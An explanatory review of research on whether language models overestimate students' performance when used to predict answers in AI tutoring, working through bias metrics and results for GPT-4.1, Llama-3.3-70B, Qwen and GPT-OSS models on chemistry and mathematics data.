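# Do language models overestimate students? Optimism in predicted performance and its risks for AI tutoring

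## How tutors use predictions of student performance, and how optimism is measured

Adaptive tutoring systems set a student problems, respond to the answers, and use an estimate of what the student can already do to choose what comes next. For decades that estimate came from statistical models that researchers fitted to records of student answers. Developers now also build tutors on large language models, the general-purpose text systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A developer can give a language model the student's past work and ask whether the next answer will be right, without first fitting it to such records. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups compared such predictions with the students' later performance to find out whether the models overestimate students, and by how much.

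*How Much Mastery is Enough Mastery?* (Zhang, Vanacore and colleagues, 2025) studied Rori, a mathematics tutor that students in seven African countries use through WhatsApp. Each short lesson covers one concept and has ten practice questions. At the time of the study, Rori let students decide when to move to the next topic. For example, a student who got seven questions right on adding fractions but missed the last one would have to judge whether they were ready to move on. If a tutor makes this decision itself, it risks premature advancement, which means moving a student on or withdrawing help before the student has mastered the skill. It also risks overpractice, which means keeping a student on a skill they have already mastered. Overestimating a student's mastery leads to premature advancement.

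### The decisions that rest on a prediction

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes a tutoring system as two nested loops. The outer loop runs once per problem and selects the next problem. The inner loop runs once per step of the student's solution and gives feedback and hints.

Some outer loops need no prediction, because the student picks from a menu or everyone works through the same sequence. An inflated estimate does no harm there. Under mastery learning, the tutor keeps assigning problems from one unit until its estimate of the student's mastery passes a threshold. Mastery here means knowing a skill well enough to move on. The threshold is usually 0.95, according to Zhang and colleagues, though some systems have used 0.8 or 0.9. A more elaborate design, which VanLehn calls macroadaptation, keeps a separate estimate for each small piece of knowledge and looks for a problem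 with a suitable mix, such as many pieces the student has mastered and just two that are new. If the tutor has overestimated the student's mastery of several pieces, the student gets a much harder problem than the designers intended.

A tutor can also use the same estimate to decide how much help to give. As the estimate rises, the tutor may move from demonstrating a procedure to offering a hint before each step, and then to letting the student try alone. It may also delay feedback for a student who is close to mastery. Teachers call this gradual withdrawal of help "fading the scaffolding". One estimate can therefore determine the pace, the difficulty and the amount of help. If it is too high, the student may move on too soon, get problems that are too hard and receive too little help.

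### Answers, mastery and understanding

A tutor learns within minutes whether a student's next answer is right, but nobody can observe mastery directly, because students can guess correctly without the skill or slip despite having it. *Foundational ASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) published 1.7 million answers that 5,000 American school students gave to mathematics problems. The students got 70.5% of the multiple-choice questions with one correct option right but only 61.7% of the questions that required them to write an answer, and the paper attributes the higher figure partly to guessing. An accurate prediction for a multiple-choice question can therefore be well above the chance that the student has the skill. A tutor that treats the two as equal would then overestimate the student's mastery, and comparing predictions with answers would not reveal the error.

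To judge a student's understanding, a tutor has to work out why the student gave a particular answer. One problem in the dataset asks how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch takes three quarters of a cup. The answer is 12. A student who writes 27 has multiplied 9 by 3 and ignored the denominator, while a student who writes 1/12 has divided three quarters by 9 instead of 9 by three quarters. Both get a zero in a record of right and wrong answers, but they need different help.

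### Knowledge tracing, and simply asking a language model

Knowledge tracing estimates what a student knows from the sequence of their past answers, in order to predict the next one. The classic method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill as something the student either has or lacks, and maintains a probability that the student has it. It describes each skill with four numbers: the chance that a student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each practice opportunity, the chance of a lucky guess, and the chance of a slip. After every answer, the method updates the mastery probability using Bayes' rule. A right answer raises it less when guessing is easy, and a wrong answer lowers it less when slips are common. Zhang and colleagues note that newer methods predict the next answer better, but the Bayesian method remains widely used because teachers can use its mastery estimates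 directly.

*Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep knowledge tracing (DKT), which replaced the yes-or-no skills with a recurrent neural network. This kind of network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarizes everything so far. At each step, the input is the exercise the student attempted and whether the answer was right. The output is the probability, for every exercise in the dataset, that this student would get it right if it came next. Training compares the probability for the exercise that did come next with the actual result, and adjusts the network to make the actual results more probable. One of the training sets held 1.4 million exercises completed by 47,495 students on the learning site Khan Academy. A tutor can use the trained network to compare candidate exercises. For one student who had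 done 50 exercises, the exercise selected by this calculation was another one on finding where a line crosses the vertical axis.

DKT has no variable for mastery, so anyone who wants a mastery estimate has to construct one. In *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren (2019) averaged the network's predictions for each student on each skill, then compared the averages with scores on a test that 598 sixth-graders took after practicing decimals. The averages matched test scores better for some skills than others, with a correlation of 0.71 for putting decimals in order but only 0.34 for completing a sequence of decimals. The test had just four questions on sequences, which probably explains part of the difference.

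Training discourages optimism in DKT. If its predictions ran ten points too high across the training records, the training error would be larger than necessary, so training pulls the average prediction toward the base rate, the share of all answers in a dataset that are correct. A language model used zero-shot, that is, with instructions but no examples or training on the task, gets no such correction. Worden and colleagues put the student's whole history into the prompt, with the text of each question, the student's response, the correct answer and any hints, and then asked how the student would do on a new question. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave only a list of exercise numbers, skill names and results, and allowed only a 0 or a 1 as output. Such a history contains the student's own success rate, but the model may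 not use it well. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on records of student answers, restores the pull toward the base rate.

In their prompt, Worden and colleagues also asked whether the student had mastered the skill. They excluded those outputs from their evaluation, reasoning that language models can predict correctness but not a hidden state such as mastery. Most of the evidence on optimism is therefore about predicted answers.

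### Four measures, worked on ten students

This section uses the notation from Pelánek's 2015 review, *Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models*. For each answer $i$ out of $n$, the model gives a probability $p_i$ that the student will be right, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table below shows an invented example in which ten students answer one question, seven of them correctly, and four models predict the results.

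| Student | Outcome | Calibrated | Inflated | Reversed | Discerning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Ben | right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Chen | right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Dina | right | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Emil | wrong | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Fay | right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Gus | right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
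| Hana | right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Ivo | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| June | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.35 |

**Mean bias** is the plainest measure of optimism: the average predicted chance of success minus the share of answers that were in fact correct.

$$\text{mean bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} o_i$$

A positive mean bias indicates overestimation. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, call the same kind of quantity "calibration bias". The Inflated model's predictions average 0.85 against a success rate of 0.70, so its mean bias is +0.15, or 15 points. The other three models' predictions average exactly 0.70, so their mean bias is zero.

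Yet those three models would lead to very different decisions in a classroom. A model can have no optimism on average and still overestimate every struggling student. Suppose a tutor moves on every student whose predicted chance of answering correctly is at least 0.9. With the Reversed model, it would advance Emil, Ivo and June, the only three who got the question wrong, and hold back the other seven. The model's bias is still zero, because overestimating each of those three by 0.91 cancels underestimating each of the others by 0.39.

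**Accuracy by outcome** reveals such failures. It converts each probability to a yes or no, usually with a cutoff of 0.5, and measures how often the model is right, separately for the student's correct and incorrect answers.

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{right}} = \frac{\#\{i: p_i \ge 0.5,\ o_i = 1\}}{\#\{i: o_i = 1\}} \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\#\{i: p_i < 0.5,\ o_i = 0\}}{\#\{i: o_i = 0\}}$$

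The Discerning model predicts correctly for all 7 students who answered correctly and all 3 who answered incorrectly. The other three models each predict correctly for the same 7 students but for none of the other 3. Their overall accuracy is 70%, the same as that of a program that prints "correct" for every student.

The cutoff discards information, however. Pelánek points out that a threshold of 0.5 separates predictions of 0.49 and 0.51 but groups 0.51 with 0.99. Accuracy by outcome counts the Calibrated model's 0.60 for Ivo and the Inflated model's 0.95 for Emil as the same mistake, even though a prediction of 0.60 might reasonably lead a teacher to check on a student and 0.95 would not.

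**Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the answers to which a model gives the probability $v$, a share of about $v$ should turn out to be correct:

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,p_i = v} o_i}{\#\{i: p_i = v\}} \approx v$$

The Calibrated model gave five students 0.80, and four of them were right. It gave the other five 0.60, and three were right, so its predictions matched the results exactly. The Inflated model's predictions were 15 points too high in both groups. The Discerning model was also miscalibrated, but in a fairly harmless way. Everyone it gave 0.85 was right and everyone it gave 0.35 was wrong, so its probabilities were too cautious at both ends. With real data, researchers group nearby probabilities together and need far more than ten answers. A well-calibrated model will have a mean bias near zero on the same answers, but a poorly calibrated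 model can also have a mean bias of zero, as the Reversed model does.

**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking. It is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. With $C$ for the set of correct answers and $I$ for the set of incorrect ones,

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|I|}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in I} v(p_i, p_j)$$

where $v(p_i, p_j)$ is 1 if $p_i$ is larger, 0.5 if the two are equal and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives 0.5. The table offers 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. The Calibrated model ranks 8 of them properly and ties on 10, so its AUC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62. The Discerning model reaches 1 and the Reversed model 0. For a sense of scale, Piech and colleagues report 0.85 for DKT on the Khan Academy records and 0.68 for Bayesian knowledge tracing. Using only each exercise's overall success rate, with no information about the student,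 gave 0.63.

The Inflated model's AUC is also 0.62, because adding 0.15 to every prediction doesn't change their order. AUC therefore can't detect optimism that raises every prediction equally, so a paper that reports only AUC doesn't show whether its model is optimistic.

Mean absolute error, the average distance between $p_i$ and $o_i$, is misleading here because it can give optimistic predictions a lower error than accurate ones. Pelánek gives the example of a student who always has a 0.7 chance of answering correctly. A model that predicts 0.7 each time has an expected absolute error of 0.42, while a model that predicts 0.9 has an error of only 0.34, even though it overestimates the student by 20 percentage points. Squaring the errors before averaging them ranks the models correctly, with 0.21 for the accurate model and 0.25 for the optimistic one.

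### When half the answers in the dataset are wrong

Mean bias depends on the model and also on the mix of answers in the test. Let $m_1$ be the model's average prediction on answers that were right, $m_0$ its average on answers that were wrong, and $b$ the base rate. Then

$$\text{mean bias} = b\,m_1 + (1-b)\,m_0 - b = m_0 - b\,\bigl(1 - (m_1 - m_0)\bigr)$$

For the Calibrated model, $m_1$ is 0.71 and $m_0$ is 0.67, so its bias is zero at the class's base rate of 0.70. If a researcher tests the same model on a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the average prediction barely changes, to 0.69, while the share of correct answers falls to 0.50. The model then appears 19 percentage points too optimistic, although its prediction for each student has not changed.

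Researchers still have a good reason to balance their data. In *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested a rule that ignores the student and predicts whichever outcome was more common for each question in the training data. It was right 67% to 69% of the time on three standard datasets. They then resampled the test answers so that every question had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the average accuracy of three trained knowledge-tracing models, including DKT, fell by between 10% and 17%. A balanced test is useful for checking whether a model has learned anything about students beyond which questions are hard, but it is a poor measure of how optimistic the model would be in a class.

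This problem affects the language-model studies. Worden and colleagues divided each student's record into blocks of ten problems and took the first right and first wrong answer from each block, where both existed. This lowered the share of correct answers from 61.5% in the full dataset to 51.3% in the test sample. By the formula above, the sampling alone would make a model that barely separates right answers from wrong ones ($m_1 - m_0$ close to zero) appear about ten points more optimistic. Accuracy by outcome and AUC are less affected because they are calculated from right and wrong answers separately or in pairs, so they don't depend on the proportion of each.

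### When the model may answer only yes or no

Suppose every student in a class has a 0.66 chance of answering correctly, and a model estimates this chance accurately for each of them. If the researcher allows only "correct" or "incorrect" as a prediction, the model will be right most often by predicting "correct" every time. It then predicts 100% success when 66% of the answers are correct, so it seems 34 percentage points too optimistic, entirely because its estimates were rounded.

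This happens with forced choices in general. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) proves that if a calibrated classifier has no useful information about individual cases, choosing the most likely class puts every case into the most common class, and the overcount equals one minus that class's true share. With perfect information there is no bias, and between these extremes the classifier's error rate limits the size of the bias. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) shows that, under simple assumptions about the data, even a classifier that makes the best possible use of its inputs overpredicts the majority class more as the inputs get weaker, until it predicts nothing else. Student answers are hard to predict, so the distortion can be large.

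Yes-or-no predictions also make AUC less informative. AUC can still be calculated from zeros and ones, but it is then just the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes. For the Calibrated model, it drops from 0.62 to 0.50, which is chance level, so the little information the predictions gave about who would struggle is lost. Borchers and colleagues do not report an AUC for yes-or-no predictions for a similar reason.

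Asking for a probability avoids the rounding, but language models may be unreliable at writing fine-grained numbers. Borchers and colleagues therefore asked for both formats on the same steps. Hooshyar and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the model output only 0 or 1 and computing the probability from the numerical scores it assigns to those two symbols before one is chosen. This requires access to the scores, which they had because they ran the model on their own hardware.

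The two distortions can add up. Suppose a model has no information about individual students and gives everyone a calibrated estimate of 0.615, the true rate in the full dataset of Worden and colleagues. If it has to answer yes or no and is tested on the sample where 51.3% of answers are right, it will predict "correct" every time. It will appear almost 49 points too optimistic, with an accuracy of 100% on right answers and 0% on wrong ones. Such a gap in accuracy is a serious defect in a tutor that has to notice struggling students, but it doesn't prove that the model's underlying estimate is too high. Data in which fewer than half of the answers are right provide a clearer test. There, rounding pushes an uninformed, calibrated model toward "incorrect", so if a model still predicts "correct" more often than students answer correctly, rounding toward the majority can't explain it.

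## GPT-4.1 predicting the next step of chemistry students

Borchers and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said at each of 630 moments in chemistry tutoring sessions and asked whether the student's next step would be correct. OpenAI released the model in April 2025, and the researchers ran it on December 30 of that year. It overestimated the students in all four versions of the test, by 6 to 47 percentage points.

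In 2023, Borchers, Zhang and colleagues recorded nine undergraduates and one graduate student for 45 to 60 minutes each as they worked on stoichiometry problems (*Using Think-Aloud Data to Understand Relations between Self-Regulation Cycle Characteristics*, 2023). Stoichiometry is the arithmetic of how much of each substance a chemical reaction uses and produces. One problem asked for the number of hydrogen atoms in a millimole of water. The students said their thoughts aloud as they worked, a method psychologists use to follow reasoning while it happens. Software transcribed the recordings, and the researchers joined everything a student said between two actions in the tutoring software into one utterance. Utterances ranged from two words, such as "Two atoms", to several sentences.

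The 2026 study used two prompts for the predictions. The short prompt contained only the student's last utterance. The long prompt added the problem statement, the student's entries so far, the box the student was working in and the tutor's feedback. In one experiment the model answered with a probability between 0 and 1, and in another with a yes or no. The researchers ran every condition twice. The two runs correlated at about 0.77 for probabilities and between 0.85 and 0.88 for yes or no, so the answers were fairly stable. They then repeated the tests with WizardLM-2-7B, a small open model from 2024.

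| Model | Answer | Prompt | Average prediction | Mean bias | Accuracy on right steps | Accuracy on wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | probability | short | 0.688 | +0.325 | 78% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | probability | long | 0.832 | +0.468 | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes or no | short | 0.421 | +0.057 | 45% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes or no | long | 0.562 | +0.198 | 62% | 47% |
| WizardLM-2 | probability | short | 0.815 | +0.452 | 95% | 5% |
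| WizardLM-2 | probability | long | 0.912 | +0.548 | 97% | 5% |
| WizardLM-2 | yes or no | short | 0.879 | +0.516 | 87% | 12% |
| WizardLM-2 | yes or no | long | 0.741 | +0.378 | 72% | 24% |

The last two columns follow from the paper's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 scores, counting any probability of 0.5 or more as a prediction of success. The base rate is the average prediction minus the mean bias. In the first row that is 0.688 − 0.325 = 0.363, so the students got about 229 of the 630 steps right and 401 wrong. With the long prompt, GPT-4.1 predicted success on about 370 of the 401 steps they got wrong.

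GPT-4.1 could barely distinguish steps that would succeed from steps that would fail. Its AUC was 0.528 with the short prompt and 0.572 with the long one. The 95% confidence interval for the short prompt, 0.480 to 0.575, includes 0.5, the AUC expected from guessing. WizardLM-2 did no better, and its yes-or-no answers predicted success slightly more often on steps the students got wrong than on steps they got right.

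The mean bias of +0.057 is much closer to zero than the rest, but mostly because errors in opposite directions cancel. With the short prompt and yes-or-no answers, GPT-4.1 predicted success on 163 steps that failed and failure on 127 steps that succeeded. The difference of 36, divided by the 630 steps, gives the bias of 0.057. The model was right on 54% of the steps, while always predicting failure would have been right on 64%.

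### A success rate of 36%

Such a low success rate leaves a lot of room for overestimation. Mean bias cannot exceed one minus the success rate, which is 0.64 here but only 0.30 in a class that gets 70% of its answers right. If GPT-4.1 had produced the same average probabilities in that class, its bias would have been about −0.01 with the short prompt and +0.13 with the long one. The short prompt gave the model almost no information, so its average of 0.69 is probably close to a general expectation about how often students succeed. That expectation would suit many school datasets but is far too high for this one. The long-prompt average of 0.83 would be too high in most classes.

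The rate is low partly because the logs record each attempt separately, so a student who fails a step three times and then gets it right adds three failures and one success. In their 2023 analysis, Borchers and colleagues also counted hint requests as incorrect attempts, which is standard practice with tutoring logs. A student who says "Let's get the second hint" and then clicks the hint button has made no chemistry mistake, but a prediction of success at that point counts as an overestimate. Excluding hint requests would probably reduce the bias, by an amount that depends on how many of the 401 failures are hint requests.

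The overestimate is still real for these students. The 36% figure did not come from resampling, and a tutor using the model in these sessions would have faced the same mix of attempts. Rounding toward the more common outcome can't explain the yes-or-no results either, because failure was more common. GPT-4.1 still predicted success on 56% of the steps with the long prompt, and WizardLM-2 on 74% or 88%, depending on the prompt.

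### Why the answer format changed the bias

Switching from probabilities to yes-or-no answers cut GPT-4.1's measured optimism by 27 points with either prompt. Rounding the probabilities would not have produced this drop. With the short prompt, GPT-4.1 gave about 77% of the steps a probability of 0.5 or more, so rounding would have turned those into predictions of success and raised its bias to about +0.41. It actually predicted success on 42% of the steps. For many steps, then, the model predicted failure in the yes-or-no format despite giving a probability of at least 0.5 when asked for a number.

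One possible cause is that language models handle numerical probabilities poorly. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the confidence models state in words or numbers is often too high. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that models asked for a confidence between 0 and 100 mostly use a few round numbers, and that a scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative answers. If GPT-4.1 tends to write 0.7 or 0.8 when it has little information, its average prediction will be high however the students perform. However, *Rescaling confidence* studied models' confidence in their own answers, and its findings may not carry over to predictions about people. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) is a closer comparison because it had Qwen3-14B predict people's numerical answers to survey questions about retirement and money. The predictions bunched together when the model was offered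 only multiples of ten instead of a free choice from 0 to 100, but they were too low on average in both formats.

The yes-or-no format can itself bias a model's answers. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that several models, including GPT-4o, answered "no" more often when a question was phrased to call for a yes or no. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models leaned strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". With the short prompt, WizardLM-2 was more optimistic in yes-or-no answers (+0.516) than in probabilities (+0.452). If GPT-4.1 leans toward "no" and WizardLM-2 toward "yes", that would explain why the format affected them so differently. This is a conjecture, since neither model's general lean has been measured on these prompts.

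The replication therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's summary. Both models overestimated the students in every condition, but only GPT-4.1 became much less optimistic when it answered yes or no. Its bias was +0.325 with probabilities and +0.057 with yes-or-no answers, and neither figure should be treated as its true bias. A tutor that compares a probability with a mastery threshold will make the larger error.

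### Why more context raised the predictions

The long prompt raised GPT-4.1's average prediction by 14 points in both formats. In the yes-or-no version, predictions of success rose by about 17 points on steps the students got right and by 12 points on steps they got wrong. The model therefore separated the two a little better, but most of the change was a general increase in predicted success, whether or not the student got the step right.

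Borchers and colleagues connect this with another experiment on the same students, in which they asked GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and produce the next thing the student would say. They compared its utterances with the real ones using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity score is close to 1 if two texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The model's utterances scored only 0.16 with the short prompt and 0.19 with the long one.

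The imitations were longer than the students' own speech and had more elaborate sentences. They were also much more similar to the preceding context, scoring 0.22 higher than the real students with the short prompt and 0.44 higher with the long one. Part of the second gap may be an artifact of the measure, because the long prompt included the problem statement, which the students had on their screens and had little reason to repeat.

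The examples are more persuasive than the scores. After a student had said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1, imitating the student, continued with "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through a solution from glucose to hydrogen. When the real student asked for help with "Let's get the second hint", the imitation had already solved the problem and explained how to get the moles of glucose by dividing the moles of hydrogen by six.

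According to the paper, more context gives the model more material for a complete solution and resolves uncertainties that a novice would leave open. The researchers compare this to the expert blind spot, experts' tendency to misjudge what beginners find hard. The explanation is plausible for the model's predictions too, but they did not test whether GPT-4.1 was most optimistic on the steps where its imitation was furthest ahead of the real students.

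A more specific explanation is that GPT-4.1 may expect students to recover easily from mistakes, and so predict success after an error message. Simulated students do recover easily. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) gave models a misconception to imitate and then gave them feedback on their answers. The simulated students dropped the misconception and solved the problem again from the model's own knowledge, and it made almost no difference whether the feedback addressed the misconception. But in the 2023 analysis of the chemistry students, when a student had just said that something was wrong, the odds that the next attempt would be correct were about a third of what they otherwise were.

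The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the long prompt added the problem, the student's entries, the current box and the feedback all at once. Adding them one at a time would show which raises the predictions. For WizardLM-2, the long prompt raised the probabilities by 10 points but lowered the yes-or-no predictions by 14, so the added context raised predictions in three of the four comparisons.

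Later work on imitation suggests that stronger models may not fix the problem. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) had models take a reading test as Norwegian fifth-graders. Real fifth-graders averaged 69%, but the simulated students got almost everything right, and more capable models imitated the real score distribution less well. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) examines 3,339 utterances from conversations with human teachers for a related problem, "competence leakage", in which a simulated child shows knowledge that its assigned profile excludes. However, answering a test as a student is a different task from predicting the student's answer, so a model that imitates students poorly might still predict their answers well.

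### Ten students and 630 attempts

The 630 attempts came from only ten students, about 63 each, and attempts by the same student tend to resemble each other. Treating them as independent makes the results look more certain than they are. Borchers and colleagues themselves warned of this in 2023 and adjusted for each student's general success rate. The 2026 paper reports ordinary t-tests on the same data and doesn't mention this adjustment.

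A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the 2023 analysis, differences between students accounted for 14% of the variation in correctness. The usual correction for grouped data is then

$$1 + (63 - 1) \times 0.14 \approx 9.7$$

which means that the 630 attempts carry about as much information as 65 independent ones, and that the standard errors should be about three times as large. The t-value for the smallest bias, +0.057, would fall from 2.12 to about 0.7, so that result would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The two biases measured with probabilities had t-values of 15.6 and 23.9 and would easily survive. The confidence intervals for AUC may also be too narrow, and the long prompt's small advantage over guessing is doubtful.

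The comparisons between prompts and between formats are more reliable because both sides of each comparison use the same 630 outcomes, which cancel when one bias is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference between the model's predictions, such as 0.832 − 0.688 for the added context. That difference could still be specific to these problems and students, since all the problems concerned stoichiometry and the students were adults who rated their experience with it at 3.4 out of 5.

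Borchers and colleagues kept the prompts minimal to see what a model does without guidance, so their results are weak evidence of what careful prompting could achieve. Neither prompt included a tally of how often the student had been right. In the 2023 analysis, everything the researchers had coded from the students' speech explained 6.5% of the variation in correctness, while differences between students explained about twice as much. GPT-4.1 therefore predicted without the most informative evidence the tutor had collected.

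## Four open models predicting school mathematics answers

Worden and colleagues gave language models a long record of each student's earlier answers, which GPT-4.1 lacked in the chemistry study. They tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found them little better than a program that always predicts success. Each model predicted success on roughly half or more of the answers that students got wrong. Much of the apparent general optimism comes from how the researchers picked the test questions. After a correction for this, only Meta's Llama-3.3-70B still predicted success far more often than students achieved it.

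### The students, the models and the prompt

The answers come from ASSISTments, a website where American teachers assign mathematics problems and students get immediate feedback. The 1.7 million answers in the FoundationalASSIST dataset date from January 2019 to July 2024, and each student completed between 211 and 421 problems, mostly from grades 6 to 8. Earlier ASSISTments datasets had no text for a language model to read, because they identified each problem by a number and recorded only whether the answer was right. FoundationalASSIST includes the text of 3,395 problems and what each student chose or typed. Students typed about 70% of the answers into a blank.

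OpenAI released GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025, Meta released Llama-3.3-70B in December 2024, and Alibaba released two versions of Qwen3-Next-80B in September 2025. Qwen Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, while Qwen Instruct answers directly. All four are well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

The prompt gave the questions, answers and hints in the student's history, the time and skill of each problem, and whether the student had looked at the solution. The instructions told the model to consider forgetting, recent answers and recurring misconceptions. They did not mention how often this student, or students in general, got problems right. The model then had to predict whether the student would get a new problem right, as a 0 or a 1, and give the student's exact answer.

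### One right and one wrong answer from each block

Worden and colleagues tested the models on 500 of the students, which gave about 27,700 predictions per model. They used each student's first 49 answers only as history. From each later block of ten answers, they took one right and one wrong answer, or a single answer if all ten had the same result. This sampling lowered the base rate from 61.5% in the full dataset to 51.3% in the test.

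The sampling rule, which takes one right and one wrong answer from each student, also made the students' records much less useful. Suppose one student gets nine problems out of ten right and another gets three out of ten. Knowing who is answering helps a great deal in predicting whether an answer is right across all twenty answers, but it doesn't help at all in the sample, because each student has one right answer and one wrong one.

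Most of the test works like this example. The 500 students averaged 344 answers each, which would give about 14,700 blocks after each student's first 49 answers. To yield 27,715 predictions, nearly nine in ten of those blocks must have supplied one correct and one incorrect answer. A student's overall success rate is the easiest thing to learn from a long record, but it was almost no help in predicting such an evenly split set of answers. A model could still do well by using the difficulty of the question or the student's weakness in a particular skill.

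### Accuracy on right and wrong answers

| Model | Overall accuracy | AUC | Accuracy on right answers | Accuracy on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.3% | 0.512 | 85.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.2% | 0.559 | 68.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen Thinking | 55.8% | 0.555 | 63.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen Instruct | 54.0% | 0.539 | 56.5% | 51.0% |
| Always predicting "correct" | 51.3% | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |

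Llama's results are closest to those of the program in the last row. It predicted success for most of the right answers and nearly as many of the wrong ones, so its predictions contain almost no information about which students will fail.

Of the four models, Qwen Instruct has the most even accuracy across students' right and wrong answers, and Worden and colleagues suggest that its behavior may be preferable where a tutor has to find struggling students. But it was only about four points more accurate on each group than random guessing that predicts "correct" 53% of the time, as often as Qwen Instruct did. Such guessing would be right on 53% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. GPT-OSS was less even but separated the two groups better, predicting success on 68% of right answers and 57% of wrong ones.

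Qwen Thinking predicted that students would answer correctly more often than Qwen Instruct did. It was seven points more accurate when students were right and six points less accurate when they were wrong, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher. The two versions were also trained differently, so written reasoning may not be the cause.

The table's rows for Llama and Qwen Thinking look inconsistent. Weighting Llama's accuracies on right and wrong answers by how common each was gives an overall accuracy of 49.9%, not the reported 52.3%. For Qwen Thinking, the same calculation gives 54.3% instead of 55.8%. This is probably because the researchers' software could not read a prediction in 1,258 of Llama's replies (4.5%) and 701 of Qwen Thinking's (2.5%). The researchers appear to have counted these replies as errors in the accuracies by outcome but left them out of the overall accuracy and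 the AUC. Dividing 49.9% by the 95.5% of Llama's replies that were readable gives 52.3%, and the same correction works for Qwen Thinking.

### The average bias at the natural success rate

The accuracies by outcome also give the share of problems on which each model predicted success. With $b$ for the base rate and $a$ for accuracy,

$$\text{predicted success rate} = b\,a_{\text{right}} + (1-b)(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

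For GPT-OSS on the test sample, the predicted rate is 0.513 × 0.682 + 0.487 × 0.566, or 0.626. Students got 0.513 of those problems right, so the mean bias is +11 points. At the full dataset's base rate, the predicted rate becomes 0.615 × 0.682 + 0.385 × 0.566, or 0.637, and the bias falls to +2 points.

| Model | Predicted success, test sample | Mean bias, test sample | Mean bias at the natural 61.5% |
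|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86% | +35 | +25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 63% | +11 | +2 |
| Qwen Thinking | 60% | +8 | −1 |
| Qwen Instruct | 53% | +2 | −8 |

ASSISTments says on its *FoundationalASSIST* page that the models as a group have a "pronounced optimism bias". At the success rate of real students, only Llama fits that description. GPT-OSS and Qwen Thinking are close to neutral, and Qwen Instruct underestimates students. Leaving out the unreadable replies would raise Llama's bias to about +27 and hardly change Qwen Thinking's.

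The correction assumes that each model would be as accurate in the full dataset as in the test, both on right answers and on wrong ones. That is doubtful, because the sampling rule selected unusually many wrong answers from strong students and right answers from weak ones. However, the average bias doesn't depend much on this assumption. If a model's predictions depended only on who the student was, its predicted success rate would be about the same in the full dataset as in the test. The biases would then be +25 for Llama, +1 for GPT-OSS, −2 for Qwen Thinking and −9 for Qwen Instruct.

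Llama's +25 could still come partly from rounding to 0 or 1, since an uninformed but calibrated model that always chose the likelier outcome would have a bias of +38. But Worden and colleagues sampled the models' answers with some randomness, using a temperature of 0.7 for Llama. At that setting, a model that assigned a 62% probability to writing a 1 would write it about 66% of the time. Llama predicted success on 86% of problems, so it favored success more than the base rate justifies. Its stated probabilities might be less lopsided than its choices between two digits, but the researchers did not ask for them.

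They suggest that the optimism comes from training on textbooks and worked solutions, which mostly show correct reasoning. That can't be the whole explanation, since all four models learned from large amounts of such text and three of them are not optimistic at the natural rate. Later training may matter too. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made Llama models more optimistic about everyday outcomes and Qwen models less optimistic, though it did not study predictions about students.

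### Missed failures and struggling students

GPT-OSS has almost no average bias at the natural rate, but it would be poor at identifying which students need help. Suppose its accuracies carried over to 1,000 ordinary answers, of which 385 are wrong. It would predict failure on 167 of the wrong answers and 196 of the 615 right ones. A tutor that offered extra help whenever GPT-OSS predicted failure would miss more than half of the failures, and more than half of its help would go to students who didn't need it for that problem.

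Worden and colleagues conclude that a tutor with Llama's bias would systematically fail to recognize struggling students. The results support this conclusion for Llama regardless of how the sampling affected them. Llama predicted failure on at most 14% of problems, so even if all those predictions were right, it would catch only about a third of the failures in an ordinary class.

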